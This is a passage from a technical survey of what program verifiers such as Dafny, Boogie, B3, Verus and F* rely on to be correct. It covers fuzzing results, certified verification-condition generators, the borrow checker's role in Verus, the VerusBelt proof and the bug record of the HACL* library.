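The team tested about 100,000 programs a day for three months and found 31 bugs. Nineteen were in Dafny's compilers, 11 in the verifier and one in the code that prints Dafny programs. Eight of the verifier bugs made Dafny reject true claims, for instance that the sequence [1] is not a prefix of [2]. The other three were soundness bugs. The team found two of them while testing the compilers and the third while writing down Dafny's rules for XDsmith, not through the tests built to find soundness bugs.

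In both soundness bugs that Irfan and colleagues describe, Dafny failed to reject an illegal program. Dafny accepted a statement that creates an array without a length, and the C# version of the program failed with an error about the missing size. Dafny also let programs build sets of functions, although it requires that a set's elements can be compared for equality. Neither example shows Dafny proving a false postcondition about a legal program.

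That is weak reassurance, because XDsmith's programs had no loops, recursion or changes to heap objects, and their specifications had no quantifiers. These features are among the most intricate to translate. Irfan and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Fonseca and others, who came across several soundness bugs in the verifier while testing systems written in Dafny.

A compiler bug, by contrast, can make a compiled program behave incorrectly even when the verifier is right. In Dafny, `{1} >= {1, 2}` tests whether the set {1} contains the set {1, 2}. Every compiler translated this superset test as a subset test, so the compiled programs printed `true`, although the verifier correctly rejected the claim. Comparing the compilers' outputs could not have exposed the bug because every compiler had it.

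In *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language*, Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues concentrated on the compilers. Their tools, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, generate programs that use a much larger part of the language, including loops and, in fuzz-d, classes. The team switched the verifier off to save time and compared the output of each program when compiled to C#, Go, Python, Java and JavaScript. They also calculated the expected output separately, to catch mistakes that all the compiled versions share. They found 24 new bugs and classified nine as "soundness issues".

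A soundness issue here means that the compiled code runs but behaves differently from the Dafny source. For example, one program puts a single array into a set, asserts that the set has one element, and prints the set's size. The assertion is true, but the compiled Java version printed 2. All nine issues are of this kind, so none is evidence that Dafny accepts false claims about source code. The affected programs still behave wrongly when deployed, and improving the verifier would not fix them.

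Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025) tested Boogie itself in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*. They wrote executable rules for a small part of the language, generated three million random programs, and compared the result of running each one with Boogie's verdict. They found no soundness bug, but about two million of the programs contained name or type errors, which Boogie rejects before it generates any verification condition.

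Of the remaining million or so, 667,408 failed an assertion when run. Boogie rejected 667,397 of these and ran out of time on the other 11. Since it gave no false verdicts in these trials, its rate of false verdicts on random programs of this kind is very probably below one in 200,000. But the programs contained only integers, Booleans, assignments, conditionals, loops and assertions. They had none of the procedure calls, quantifiers, maps, axioms or loop invariants that translated Dafny programs depend on heavily.

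The study found 65,347 correct programs that Boogie rejected, about a fifth of all the correct ones. In one example, a loop runs only while the variable `s` is true, but `s` starts as false, so the loop never runs. Because the loop body assigns to `s`, Boogie gives `s` an arbitrary value when it cuts the loop, and then fails to prove an assertion in code that can never execute.

### Proofs about parts of the chain

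Researchers have been proving simple verification condition generators correct since at least 1995, but Parthasarathy and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody used the resulting tools in practice. Boogie has over 30,000 lines of C# and changes constantly, so a proof about the whole program would be very hard to write and keep up to date. Parthasarathy and colleagues instead had Boogie produce a certificate for each successful run.

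This took only 143 added or changed lines in Boogie's existing code, plus a new module that writes a proof for Isabelle. The proof goes backward through the stages. If the verification condition is valid, no assertion in the renamed program can fail. It follows that none can fail in the version with cut loops, or in the program Boogie started from. The proof does not depend on how Boogie identified the loops or chose the new names. If Boogie had missed the variable i in the example above, Isabelle could not have completed the proof.

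The method produced certificates for 89 of 95 programs from Boogie's test suite. For ten further examples, mostly textbook algorithms, Isabelle took 17 to 66 seconds to check each certificate, and the certificates were 40 to 89 times as long as the programs. That is acceptable for a check that a team runs once, on the final version.

The certificates assume that the solver was right about the verification condition. They do not cover the earlier step in which Boogie replaces procedure calls with their specifications. The most serious gap for Dafny users is that the certificates do not support maps. Dafny represents its heap as a map, so the certificates cannot cover ordinary Dafny programs. They also do not cover Dafny's earlier translation into Boogie, which Parthasarathy and colleagues left to future work.

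A later project certified a translation of that sort for Viper, an intermediate verification language in which code may use a memory location only while it holds permission to do so. Verifiers such as Prusti, for Rust, and VerCors, for concurrent programs, use Viper, but Dafny, Verus and F* do not. One of Viper's routes to a solver goes through Boogie. As Losavio and colleagues report, *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024) applied run-by-run certification to the step from Viper into Boogie. The certification does not cover the translation from the source language into Viper, or the work that Boogie and the solver do afterwards. For Dafny, the project is evidence that researchers can certify a front end's translation.

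Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, bypassed Boogie. They defined the meaning of a subset of Dafny in the proof assistant HOL4, then wrote a new VC generator and a new compiler and proved both correct there. The subset has recursive methods, loops and arrays, but no classes or datatypes. The compiler produces CakeML, a language that already has a verified compiler to machine code.

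Their main example is McCarthy's 91 function, which uses nested recursion to return 91 for every input up to 100 and n − 10 for every larger input n. The final theorem states that the compiled CakeML function returns these values. Dafny's ordinary parser reads the source file, but a parsing error could not make the theorem false, because the theorem does not mention that file. This removes the parser from the trusted computing base, which few other verification results do.

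The new generator has no connection to an SMT solver, so Nezamabadi and colleagues proved its verification conditions by hand. They did this for the 91 function and for a method that swaps two array elements, but did not attempt two other examples because the manual approach does not scale. Their HOL4 definition fills a new array with a default value, whereas Dafny lets the elements have any value. A program that relies on the default could therefore be correct under the HOL4 definition but wrong under Dafny's.

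### B3 and the question of circularity

B3 is a new intermediate verification language whose design draws on two decades of experience with Boogie. In *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, Gladshtein and Leino (2026) wrote a VC generator for B3 in Dafny and used Dafny to prove it sound. They proved that, for any set of procedures that call only one another, every procedure meets its specification if all their verification conditions are valid.

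The generator handles each path separately, so each branch of `Abs` gets its own condition. For the first branch, it creates a new name r′ for the result, collects the facts x < 0 and r′ = −x, and produces the condition that these facts imply r′ ≥ 0 ∧ (r′ = x ∨ r′ = −x). Gladshtein and Leino write that solvers perform more steadily with separate conditions than with one combined formula, but that there are more conditions to prove.

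Loops made the theorem harder to state. The simplest definition of a loop, "run the body, then run the loop again", is easy for a reader to check but awkward for Dafny's automation. Gladshtein and Leino therefore added a second definition, by which a loop is correct if a suitable invariant exists. They proved the generator sound under the second definition, then proved that the second definition implies the first.

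The last step needs coinduction, a form of reasoning that can handle runs that never end. For example, an infinite loop with an empty body cannot fail an assertion, so the generator rightly produces no conditions for it. An ordinary inductive definition would count the loop as correct only if a finite chain of rules established it. No such chain exists, because each step leads back to the same loop, so the soundness theorem would be false. Under a coinductive definition, the loop is correct because no step ever leads to a failure.

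The development has about 4,700 lines, and one person with no previous experience of Dafny proofs completed it in four months. It omits the translation from a source language into B3 and the conversion of the conditions into solver input. It also omits axioms, so it does not yet cover a prelude like Dafny's. A procedure without a body counts as correct by definition, so the theorem does not guard against a false `{:extern}` contract.

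The public B3 tool has also changed since the version in the proof. It keeps shared assumptions in the solver and reuses them for each branch. If the tool failed to remove x < 0 before starting the second branch of `Abs`, the solver would have both x < 0 and x ≥ 0, and would return "unsatisfiable" whatever code the branch contained. Sundance's mishandling of `pop` caused the same type of error.

Dafny checked the soundness proof, so the result depends on Dafny's translation, Boogie and Z3. These are older tools, and the argument isn't circular because B3 played no part in checking the proof. If B3's generator overlooked a changed variable when it cut a loop, one of the lemmas about the generator would be false, and Dafny would accept that lemma only because of some unrelated bug. Such a coincidence is unlikely if the team is honest. Even if Boogie made the same mistake with loops, it would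 matter only where the proof itself contained a loop, and the generator and its proof rely mainly on recursion and induction.

A more realistic threat is a contradiction in Dafny's encoding of some rarely used feature, which could make a false lemma pass regardless of its subject. The roughly 100 lines of coinductive proof depend on such a feature. None of the test campaigns described above checked how the verifier handles that feature, and XDsmith's programs did not even include ordinary recursion.

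The dependence would become circular if Dafny switched from Boogie to B3 and then used B3 to recheck the theorem. A B3 bug that added contradictory assumptions to its queries could then help the proof that B3 has no such bug pass the check. The original check through Boogie would still count as evidence, because that bug could not have affected it.

Gladshtein and Leino used AI only for code completion, so no program was searching for a weakness in Dafny when they wrote the proof. Redoing the proof in HOL4 or Isabelle would replace Dafny, Boogie and Z3 in the trusted computing base with a kernel, which Dafny-style verifiers built in Lean already rely on. Many of the steps that Z3 now proves automatically would then have to be proved by hand.

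## Verus and the Rust compiler it relies on

Dafny describes the heap as a map and leaves Z3 to work out which objects a call may have changed. Verus leaves most of that work to the Rust compiler, which already tracks which parts of a program may write to which memory. This makes Verus's formulas much smaller, but a bug in the compiler's checks can then produce a false verdict. In *Verus*, Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024) list four things that every Verus result depends on: the top-level specifications, Verus itself, the solvers and the Rust compiler.

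### From Rust source to a solver query

Verus users write programs, specifications and proofs in an extended form of Rust. Each function has a mode. An `exec` function is ordinary code, a `spec` function is a mathematical definition for use in specifications, and a `proof` function is a lemma. Specifications and proofs are ghost code, which exists only for verification. A run of Verus goes through these steps:

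1. Rust's own parser and type checker process the whole file, including the ghost code. The borrow checker, which enforces Rust's rules on sharing memory, also examines executable code and proofs.
2. Verus translates the compiler's representation of the program into VIR, a simplified subset of Rust.
3. Verus translates VIR into a second language, AIR, from which it writes the queries for Z3. Each query also contains Verus's prelude.
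4. If the user wants an executable, Verus erases the ghost code, and the Rust compiler turns the rest into machine code.

RustRepo's *Verified Rust for low-level systems code*, a copy of an older Verus README, gives Verus's translation sequence as Rust, VIR, AIR and Z3. Some summaries wrongly add Viper, probably because Prusti, which uses Viper, also has a representation named VIR. VIR stands for "Viper intermediate representation" in Prusti's documentation and "verification intermediate language" in Verus.

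Verus does not use Boogie either, but its treatment of generic types follows Boogie's. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023), the first paper on the tool, describes one function that wraps an integer as a value of a general type, `Poly`, and another that unwraps it. These functions carry the same risk as Dafny's boxes.

As in Dafny, recursive specifications and proofs must provably terminate, but executable code may run forever.

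### What Verus takes from the borrow checker

In Rust, each value has one owner. Other code can borrow the value through any number of read-only references or through a single mutable reference, but never both at once. Verus relies on Rust's borrow checker to enforce these rules and does not recheck them in Z3.

The 2023 paper illustrates the benefit with a function that moves money between accounts. In current syntax it reads:

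```
fn transfer_funds(orig: &mut Account, dest: &mut Account, amount: u64)
    requires
        old(orig).balance >= amount,
        old(dest).balance + amount < u64::MAX,
    ensures
        dest.balance == old(dest).balance + amount,
        orig.balance == old(orig).balance - amount,
{
    orig.balance = orig.balance - amount;
    dest.balance = dest.balance + amount;
}
```

Verus represents each mutable reference by two constants, the value before the call and the value after it. If o and d are the starting balances and o′ and d′ the final ones, the body gives o′ = o − amount and d′ = d + amount. These equations are the postcondition, and the formula contains no term for the heap.

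In Dafny, the accounts would be objects, and `orig` and `dest` could be the same object. A transfer from an account to itself leaves its balance unchanged, so the postconditions would fail until the programmer added `requires orig != dest`. Verus doesn't need this precondition because the borrow checker rejects any call that borrows one account mutably twice.

If a bug in the borrow checker let through a call that transferred 20 from account a to itself, both postconditions would describe the same account. Verus could then assume a′ = a + 20 and a′ = a − 20, which contradict each other, so every later assertion would verify.

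The smaller formulas make verification much faster. When Lattuada and colleagues moved IronKV, a distributed key-value store, from Dafny to Verus, the queries shrank from 352 megabytes to 17, and verification time on one core fell from 445 seconds to 41. In a smaller test that repeatedly added elements to four linked lists, Verus needed about 1.6 milliseconds more for each addition, while Dafny's time rose steeply. Two other Rust verifiers, Prusti and Creusot, also slowed disproportionately, so reliance on Rust's rules cannot explain the whole gain. Verus also keeps its specification functions simple and chooses few patterns for its quantifiers.

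The Rust compiler is part of the trusted computing base because it produces the executable. Verus also relies on the compiler's borrow checker when proving code correct, so a bug there can make the proof wrong.

### The absolute value in 32 bits

In Verus, the absolute-value function could read:

```
fn abs(x: i32) -> (r: i32)
    requires x > i32::MIN,
    ensures r >= 0 && (r == x || r == -x),
{
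    if x < 0 { -x } else { x }
}
```

The type `i32` holds integers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Without the `requires` line, Verus reports a possible overflow at `-x`, because it has to prove

−2³¹ ≤ x < 0 → −x ≤ 2³¹ − 1

and x = −2³¹ is a counterexample. With the precondition, the function verifies, but every caller must prove that its argument is not that number. The Dafny version needed no precondition because Dafny's integers have no limits. Verus's guide gives a similar example, in which a function that multiplies an 8-bit integer by 8 verifies only for inputs from −16 to 15.

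Verus represents a 32-bit machine integer in Z3 as a mathematical integer with a restricted range. Arithmetic in the formula is exact, so it matches the program only when no operation overflows. If Verus omitted the overflow check for negation, Z3 could correctly prove that −x is positive for every negative x. But by default, an optimised Rust build would return −2,147,483,648 unchanged when x is that value, the lowest a 32-bit integer can hold. A certificate for Z3's answer would not reveal the mistake, so Verus's description of Rust is part of the trusted computing base.

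Verus's model of Rust can also differ from the language harmlessly. When code converts the number 257 to an 8-bit type, Rust keeps the lowest eight bits and returns 1. Verus by default assumes only that the result is some 8-bit value, so it may fail to prove something true about the result, but it cannot prove anything false. Verus also allows by default for both 32-bit and 64-bit versions of `usize`, the type Rust uses for sizes and positions, so a proof has to work for both.

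### Separate tools for difficult arithmetic

Mathematical integers make some facts about machine numbers hard to prove. For these, a programmer can ask Verus to use a different method for a single claim:

- `by (bit_vector)` treats numbers as strings of bits. It can prove that `x & 511` equals `x % 512`, since both keep the lowest nine bits of x.
- `by (nonlinear_arith)` sends Z3 a separate query about multiplication or division. The query contains only the facts that the programmer repeats in the claim, which makes Z3 more predictable.
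- `by (integer_ring)` proves equations about remainders, for example that b − a is divisible by c if a and b both are. Verus uses the computer algebra system Singular for this.
- Proof by computation uses an interpreter inside Verus to evaluate an expression, then sends whatever remains to the solver. It suits large tables of precomputed values, such as those in checksum code.

Lattuada and colleagues describe these tools as trusted because the main query assumes their results. A bug in the interpreter could add a false fact to that query, and Z3 would then reason correctly from it. To verify a page table, the part of an operating system that maps memory addresses, they used the bit-vector mode 62 times, the nonlinear mode 39 times and computation 11 times.

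Verus also has a mode for EPR, a restricted logic without arithmetic that Z3 can often handle fully automatically. The mode is designed to connect with ordinary Verus proofs without adding any new trusted component.

### Assumptions and library axioms

Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*, a page of the user guide, lists the ways in which users can introduce unchecked assumptions. With the guide's other pages, it gives the following picture:

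- `assume(P)` makes Verus accept P without proof, as in Dafny.
- The attribute `external_body` on a proof function turns the lemma into an axiom.
- On an executable function, `external_body` makes Verus accept the specification and ignore the body. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* uses a correct Fibonacci function that lacks the loop invariants for a proof. Verus would accept the same specification if the body always returned 0.
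- `assume_specification` attaches an unproved specification to an existing function, such as the standard library's `swap`.
- An external trait specification makes a promise on behalf of many types at once. A trait is a set of functions that a type can implement. Verus' *External trait specifications* warns that Verus assumes every implementation obeys the specification, even one that nobody has written yet. In its example, an encoder must return a number at least as large as its input. If someone later links in an encoder that returns 0, the proof no longer applies.
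- The attribute `external` makes Verus ignore an item, which is usually harmless because verified code cannot call it. Trait implementations are an exception. The line `unsafe impl Send for X` tells Rust that values of type X may safely move to another thread. Even if Verus ignores the line, the Rust compiler reads it and may accept a program it would otherwise reject.

Most projects also import assumptions that their programmers did not write. Verus's standard library, vstd, contains specifications for much of Rust's standard library, including the growable array `Vec` and the lookup table `HashMap`. Verus treats these specifications as axioms, so an error in the one for `Vec` could affect almost any project. The library code they describe often uses Rust's `unsafe` operations, for which the compiler cannot check every safety rule. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* notes that the safety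 of these operations depends on the developer's reasoning, which usually appears only in comments.

vstd limits the danger for common traits. Its specification of equality applies only to types that "obey" it. The library proves that integers and booleans do and doesn't assume that other types do, but a programmer can add that assumption explicitly.

Projects can also need many assumptions of their own. The verified page table has 400 lines of executable code and 1,117 trusted lines, which include a description of how the processor translates addresses. If that description is wrong, the proof does not show that the code works correctly on the real processor.

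### VerusBelt's proof about pointers and permissions

Rust's ownership rules are too strict for some data structures, such as doubly linked lists, in which two neighbours may point to the same node. Rust programmers can build such a list with `unsafe` operations and take responsibility for its safety. Verus instead provides types whose operations have preconditions.

One of them, `PPtr`, is a pointer that code can copy freely. To use it, the program must hold a `PointsTo` permission, a ghost object that records an address and the value stored there. The borrow checker stops the program from duplicating this permission. Freeing the memory uses up the permission, so the program cannot read the memory afterwards through any copy of the pointer.

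A false verdict from Verus can undermine Rust's memory safety. Safe Rust is supposed to prevent invalid memory access whatever mistakes the programmer makes. For some of Verus' special types, that protection depends on verification, as *Memory safety is conditional on verification* explains. If Verus wrongly accepts a precondition on one of these types, the program may read freed memory.

Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues (2026), in *VerusBelt*, gave the first soundness proof for a large part of this system and checked it in Rocq. They covered these special types:

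- `PPtr` and `PCell`, with their permissions. A `PCell` is a container whose contents code can change through a shared reference.
- `LocalInvariant` and `AtomicInvariant`, ghost containers that hold permissions. Code can open one through a shared reference and take the permission out for a while. The atomic version works across threads, but code may perform only one atomic operation while it is open.
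- Resource algebras, which let users define their own ghost objects and rules for updating them.
- Storage protocols, which control the change between exclusive and read-only access, as in a lock that admits many readers or one writer.

The proof combines these with ordinary Rust features, including references, boxes, recursive types and threads. It gives each type a meaning in Iris, a logic for reasoning about the ownership of memory. A `PPtr` is only an address, while a `PointsTo` is ownership of the memory at an address and takes up no space at run time. Rust's standard owning pointer, `Box`, amounts to the two together.

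Every operation also has a specification Φ, which converts a condition wanted afterwards into the condition needed beforehand. Take the operation that borrows the contents of a `PCell`. The cell has an identity γ, and the permission contains an identity γ′ and a value z. In simplified form, for any condition φ on the result,

Φ(φ)(γ, (γ′, z)) = (γ = γ′ ∧ φ(z))

The caller must show that the permission belongs to this cell and that φ holds for the stored value.

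The soundness theorem is about a function f that takes no arguments and returns the empty value. It applies when f has the trivial specification

Φ_triv(φ)(m)(π) = φ(())(m)(π)

where m is the set of currently open invariants and π is a table of future values. With this specification, f makes no demands of its own on its caller. The theorem states that f will then never cause undefined behaviour when it runs under VerusBelt's rules.

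To use the theorem, one type-checks f and then proves a condition. Type-checking f combines the specifications of its steps into a single Φ, and the condition is that Φ_triv(φ)(m)(π) implies Φ(φ)(m)(π) for every φ, m and π. Verus works in a similar order. Rust checks the types, then Z3 usually proves the resulting condition.

Work on the proof exposed a soundness error that had existed in Verus for several years. While a `LocalInvariant` is open, the program must not destroy it or move it to another thread, because the permission inside could then end up in two places. Verus had a constraint to prevent this, but it took effect when the code closed the `LocalInvariant`, so it did nothing if the code entered an infinite loop first. VerusBelt's typing rules instead track the constraints for every open `LocalInvariant`.

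### A future value that determines a present one

In June 2026, Verus functions could take mutable references as arguments but could not return them or put them in containers. Hance and colleagues worked out how to remove these limits safely. They adapted an earlier method that describes a mutable reference by its current value and the value it will have when the borrow ends. Since the final value is not yet known, the proof represents it with a prophecy variable, whose value a later step determines.

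A careless combination of prophecy variables and ghost code leads to a contradiction:

```
let mut var = Ghost(0);
let mut_ref = &mut var;
let x = Ghost(*future(mut_ref) + 1);
*mut_ref = x;
assert(var == var + 1);
```

`Ghost` stores the value of a specification expression. If ρ is the final value of `mut_ref`, the third line computes ρ + 1 and the fourth writes it through the reference. No later line changes it, so the final value is also ρ + 1, which gives the contradiction ρ = ρ + 1. The assertion would then pass, as would any other claim.

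Hance and colleagues remove the paradox by forbidding `Ghost` to take an argument that depends on a future value. The argument may use `current(mut_ref)`, but not `future(mut_ref)`. In their model, a mutable reference contains its current value and the name of its prophecy variable. Only the table π maps that name to a value, and the argument of `Ghost` may depend on anything except π. The expression ρ + 1 breaks this rule because its value depends on π. Hance and colleagues proved this restricted version sound. The paradox affects a proposed extension, so it is not evidence of a bug in Verus as of June 2026.

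### What the proof leaves out

VerusBelt is a proof about a model of Verus's types, and Hance and colleagues did not try to verify the tool's code. They exclude four parts of the trusted computing base:

- The translation from Rust to verification conditions. They also converted the specifications of Verus's special types into their own notation by hand.
- The axioms for library types such as `Vec` and `HashMap`.
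- The solvers, including Z3 and Singular.
- The erasure of ghost code. VerusBelt treats ghost objects as ordinary Rust values of size zero, whereas Verus removes them before compilation. If Verus mistakenly erased an infinite loop, the compiled program could reach code that the proof had treated as unreachable.

The model also simplifies Rust, including its memory layout and pointer rules. The 2023 paper by Lattuada and colleagues proves that ghost code terminates, using a smaller model that does cover erasure but leaves out concurrency, mutable borrowing and the generation of verification conditions. Neither proof covers erasure for the full set of types in VerusBelt.

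The three Verus bugs that Philipp lists are all in the translation that VerusBelt excludes. With the error in the `LocalInvariant` check, that makes at least four known soundness bugs in Verus, which is too few to estimate how many remain.

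## F* and the cryptographic libraries verified with it

Verus takes its types from Rust and adds specifications beside them. In F*, the specification can be part of the type. The absolute-value function could read:

```
let abs (x:int) : r:int{r >= 0 /\ (r == x \/ r == -x)} =
  if x < 0 then -x else x
```

The condition in braces is a refinement. It narrows `int` to the integers that satisfy the specification, so F* has to verify the function to type-check it.

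Lean and Rocq are also based on dependent types, which can mention values as this one mentions `x`. In all three languages a proposition can be a type, and a term of that type is a proof of it. Lean and Rocq require the term because their kernels check nothing else, but F* usually does not. F*'s *Interfacing with an SMT solver* gives the example of using the number 17 where a program needs a non-negative integer. In Lean, the number must come with a proof that 17 ≥ 0. F* sends the claim to Z3 and, if Z3 confirms it, accepts 17 alone. This leaves no proof term for a kernel to recheck, so F* belongs with Dafny and Verus, although its types resemble Lean's.

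F* even uses the solver to decide whether two types are the same. Suppose `vec n` is the type of lists with n elements, and a function needs a `vec (a + b)` but receives a `vec (b + a)`. In Lean, the programmer has to convert one into the other with a proof that a + b = b + a. F* lets Z3 prove the equation and then treats the types as interchangeable. "SMT Equality and Extensionality in F*", a page from F*'s wiki, compares this to definitional equality, the built-in equality that other type checkers apply automatically. If an error in Z3 or the encoding led F* to accept a false equation, F* could give a value the wrong type.

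Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University, used F* to build verified software for secure web connections. Brzuska, Fromherz, Kohlweiss and colleagues (2025) recall in *Project Everest* that the team wanted to pass some F* proof obligations to Lean, then also being developed at Microsoft Research, but found the integration too difficult, partly because the two languages treat equality differently. A full build of the project's 1.3 million lines of F* now sends Z3 about 66,000 queries, which cover about 622,000 proof obligations. F* can also settle obligations with tactics or by evaluating expressions, but the team has no easy way to count those.

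### Types and functions in first-order logic

Z3's input language is first-order. It can express statements about all integers, but it cannot treat functions as values, and its types are far simpler than F*'s. F* therefore turns almost everything into a single kind of value, `Term`, and uses a predicate, `HasType`, to record which F* type a term has.

Z3's built-in integers need a wrapper before they can be terms. The F* book shows how to log what F* sends to the solver. With shorter names and without the labels that F* adds to each axiom, the part about integers is:

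```
(declare-fun box (Int) Term)
(declare-fun unbox (Term) Int)
(assert (forall ((i Int))
  (! (= (unbox (box i)) i)
     :pattern ((box i)))))
```

The wrapper `box`, which F* calls `BoxInt`, does the same job as Dafny's boxes, and the axiom ensures that different integers have different boxes. In solver input, `assert` introduces an assumption, whereas in Dafny or F* it states something to be proved. The pattern makes Z3 apply the axiom whenever a wrapped integer appears.

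Addition unwraps two terms, adds the integers and wraps the sum. A refinement becomes an equivalence, so a term has type `nat` exactly when it has type `int` and its unwrapped value is at least 0. The book's query for a function much like `abs` has the same form as the one in the Dafny example, apart from the wrappers.

Z3 could keep replacing a recursive call with its definition forever, so F* limits the replacements with a counter called fuel. Each replacement uses one unit, and when none are left, Z3 can no longer expand the function. With one unit, Z3 cannot prove that the factorial of 1 is 1, because it expands factorial 1 but not factorial 0. This is an example of incompleteness, which the user can address by allowing more fuel.

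A missing type condition could be a soundness bug. Take a function that counts the binary digits of a natural number:

```
let rec bits (n:nat) : nat =
  if n = 0 then 0 else 1 + bits (n / 2)
```

F* accepts `bits` because n / 2 is smaller than n for every positive n. The axiom for `bits` applies only to terms of type `nat`. If the encoder left out that condition, Z3 could also use the axiom for n = −1. F* rounds integer division as Dafny does, so −1 / 2 is −1, and the axiom would give the contradiction bits(−1) = 1 + bits(−1).

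F* also needs a way to represent functions used as values. It gives `factorial` a token, an ordinary term that stands for the function, and adds an axiom that applying the token to x gives factorial(x). A program can then pass the token to other functions. F* also moves functions defined inside other functions to the top level, a step called lambda lifting. If a function with a parameter x contains the inner function "take y and return x + y", the lifted version takes both x and y. If the lifted version omitted x, "add 1" and "add 2" would share one definition, and Z3 could prove that 3 + 1 = 3 + 2.

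Z3 has a built-in theory of datatypes, but F* uses it only for fuel, because F*'s datatypes are more complicated. For each datatype a user defines, F* writes new axioms about its constructors. A user who adds a type or a function also adds axioms to every later query, and the encoder has to get all of them right. Even an almost empty module comes with about 150,000 lines of definitions and comments from F*'s standard modules, compared with about 6,000 lines in the Verus query about the loop invariant.

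### What has to be right

For code that ends up running as C, the trusted computing base includes:

- F*'s type checker. It also generates the verification conditions. The type of a function that changes memory contains a formula that works backward from the postcondition, much like Φ in VerusBelt.
- The encoding just described, and the prelude of standard definitions.
- Z3, whose record of wrong answers applies here as it does to Dafny and Verus.
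- Unchecked assumptions. `assume P` works as it does in Dafny, and `admit()` can stand in for a result of any type. A `val` declaration states a name and its type. If no implementation follows, F* treats the declaration as an axiom. A build can also tell F* to accept every solver query in a module without sending it.
- Extraction, which turns F* into C, and the C compiler.

KaRaMeL, the program that writes the C code, accepts only part of F*. Most of its input is in Low*, a subset of F* modeled on C. Low* describes memory much as Dafny does, but its memory rules are an F* library with proofs, whereas Dafny's are built into the verifier. F* can therefore catch errors in those proofs, but it cannot check that the C code treats memory as the library describes.

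In 2017, KaRaMeL's developers proved on paper that translation from a minimal version of its input language is correct. The proof covered the design, but the program itself is unverified OCaml. KaRaMeL has since gained many features outside that minimal version and now has more than 80 passes. Several deal with datatypes, for instance by turning a type whose constructors carry no data into a C enumeration and one with a single constructor into a C struct. Some of this work only makes the code more readable, but Microsoft's C compiler rejected one program until KaRaMeL reduced the nesting of its structs. The developers keep each pass small so people can audit it. A mistake in any of them could make the C program behave differently from the F* program that Z3 helped verify.

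Readable C also helped persuade companies to use the code, because they could maintain it themselves if the research team disappeared. Brzuska and colleagues write that reducing the trusted computing base matters but does not always determine whether anyone adopts verified software.

Some of Project Everest's fastest code is assembly written in a language called Vale. The Vale tool generates a representation of the program and lemmas about it. F* checks these lemmas, so it should reject a bad one. Users must still trust the description of the processor and the short program that prints the assembly instructions.

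F*'s developers still find errors in the type checker. Their December 2025 release fixed one in the subtyping of function types, which had produced ill-typed verification conditions. Another fix corrected the conditions F* generates for pattern matches, in which a variable could refer to the wrong thing. Both errors could change the claim that reaches Z3, though the developers do not call either a soundness bug in their short descriptions. The same release began to include universe levels in the encoding, whereas the encoding described in the F* book omits them. These levels stop a type from containing itself, which would lead to a paradox.

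### Two attempts to prove parts of F* correct

In 2012, Strub, Swamy, Fournet and Chen used Coq to certify F*'s type checker. They wrote the core of the checker in F*, with a specification that allowed it to produce only valid typing derivations. They then ran the checker on its own source code and exported the resulting derivation to Coq, which checked it against a formalization of F*'s type system, so the certification did not rest on F* alone. After this one check, users could rely on the type checker without running Coq on every program.

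By 2015 F*'s developers had found the original type system too weak for the proofs they wanted, so they redesigned and reimplemented F*. They added full dependent types and removed affine types, which limit how often a program may use a value. Brzuska and colleagues describe the new system as a complete redesign, so the 2012 certificate does not cover the type checker people use today.

The other attempt concerned the encoding. In "From F* to SMT", Aguirre, Hriţcu and colleagues (2016) reported that they were formalizing it in Coq for pF* ("pico F*"), a small language with natural numbers, refinements, dependent function types and recursive functions. A later paper by the same team, "Towards a Provably Correct Encoding from F* to SMT", proved the encoding sound, but by hand and for a version of the language without recursive functions.

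Write E for the encoding and Γ for the definitions and assumptions in force. The main theorem concerns any well-formed F* formula φ:

If first-order logic can prove E(φ) from E(Γ), then φ is valid in F* under Γ.

A common way to prove such a result is to show that whatever makes the original assumptions true also makes their translation true. That requires a mathematical model of F*'s types, which researchers were still developing. Aguirre and colleagues instead started from the first-order proof, put it into a standard form in which each step breaks down a known fact, and translated those steps back into F* reasoning.

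Aguirre and colleagues' theorem applies to intuitionistic logic, where refuting "not φ" is not enough to prove φ. Z3 uses classical logic and tries to prove every goal by refuting its negation, so the theorem does not yet cover the solver's reasoning, even for pF*. They suggested two ways to close this gap. They also left for later an optimization in which F* omits some type conditions because its patterns should already restrict Z3 to terms of the right type. A pattern is only a hint about where to use an axiom, so an axiom that is safe only because of its pattern could cause a contradiction if the solver used it elsewhere.

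The team hoped to have a proof assistant check the work and to translate Z3's proofs back into F* terms, which would take Z3 out of the trusted computing base. The F* book still describes the formalization as work in progress, and its chapter on the solver lists the encoding and Z3 among the things users must trust.

### HACL* and its C stubs

HACL* is the cryptographic library from Project Everest. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python use code from it. It covers widely used methods for encryption, hashing, key exchange and digital signatures. F* has checked the code for memory safety and against mathematical specifications.

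Bhargavan (2026) describes the error record of HACL* in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He helped create the library and is now chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography. About 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines are C stubs, small pieces of unverified supporting code that come with KaRaMeL.

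Between 2017 and 2026, the developers twice found a mistake in the specifications and had to change the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs. A typical bug involved endianness, the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number, and appeared when somebody ran the library on a machine that the developers' automatic tests did not cover. There is only about one line of stub for every 75 lines of generated code, so the errors were concentrated in a small part of the library.

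Bhargavan mentions no case in which F* or Z3 accepted a false claim about HACL*, but he helped build the library and gives no total for the stub bugs. Users also notice a crash on an unusual processor much sooner than a rare arithmetic error in code they believe to be proved. Still, HACL* has run in Firefox and Linux for years, and outside developers have reviewed and tested it there.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in newer libraries

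Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, is written in Rust. For recent algorithms, its developers write the Rust code directly, and a tool called hax translates it into F* for verification. Two of these algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are meant to withstand quantum computers. Two parties use ML-KEM (US standard FIPS 203) to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA (US standard FIPS 204) produces digital signatures.

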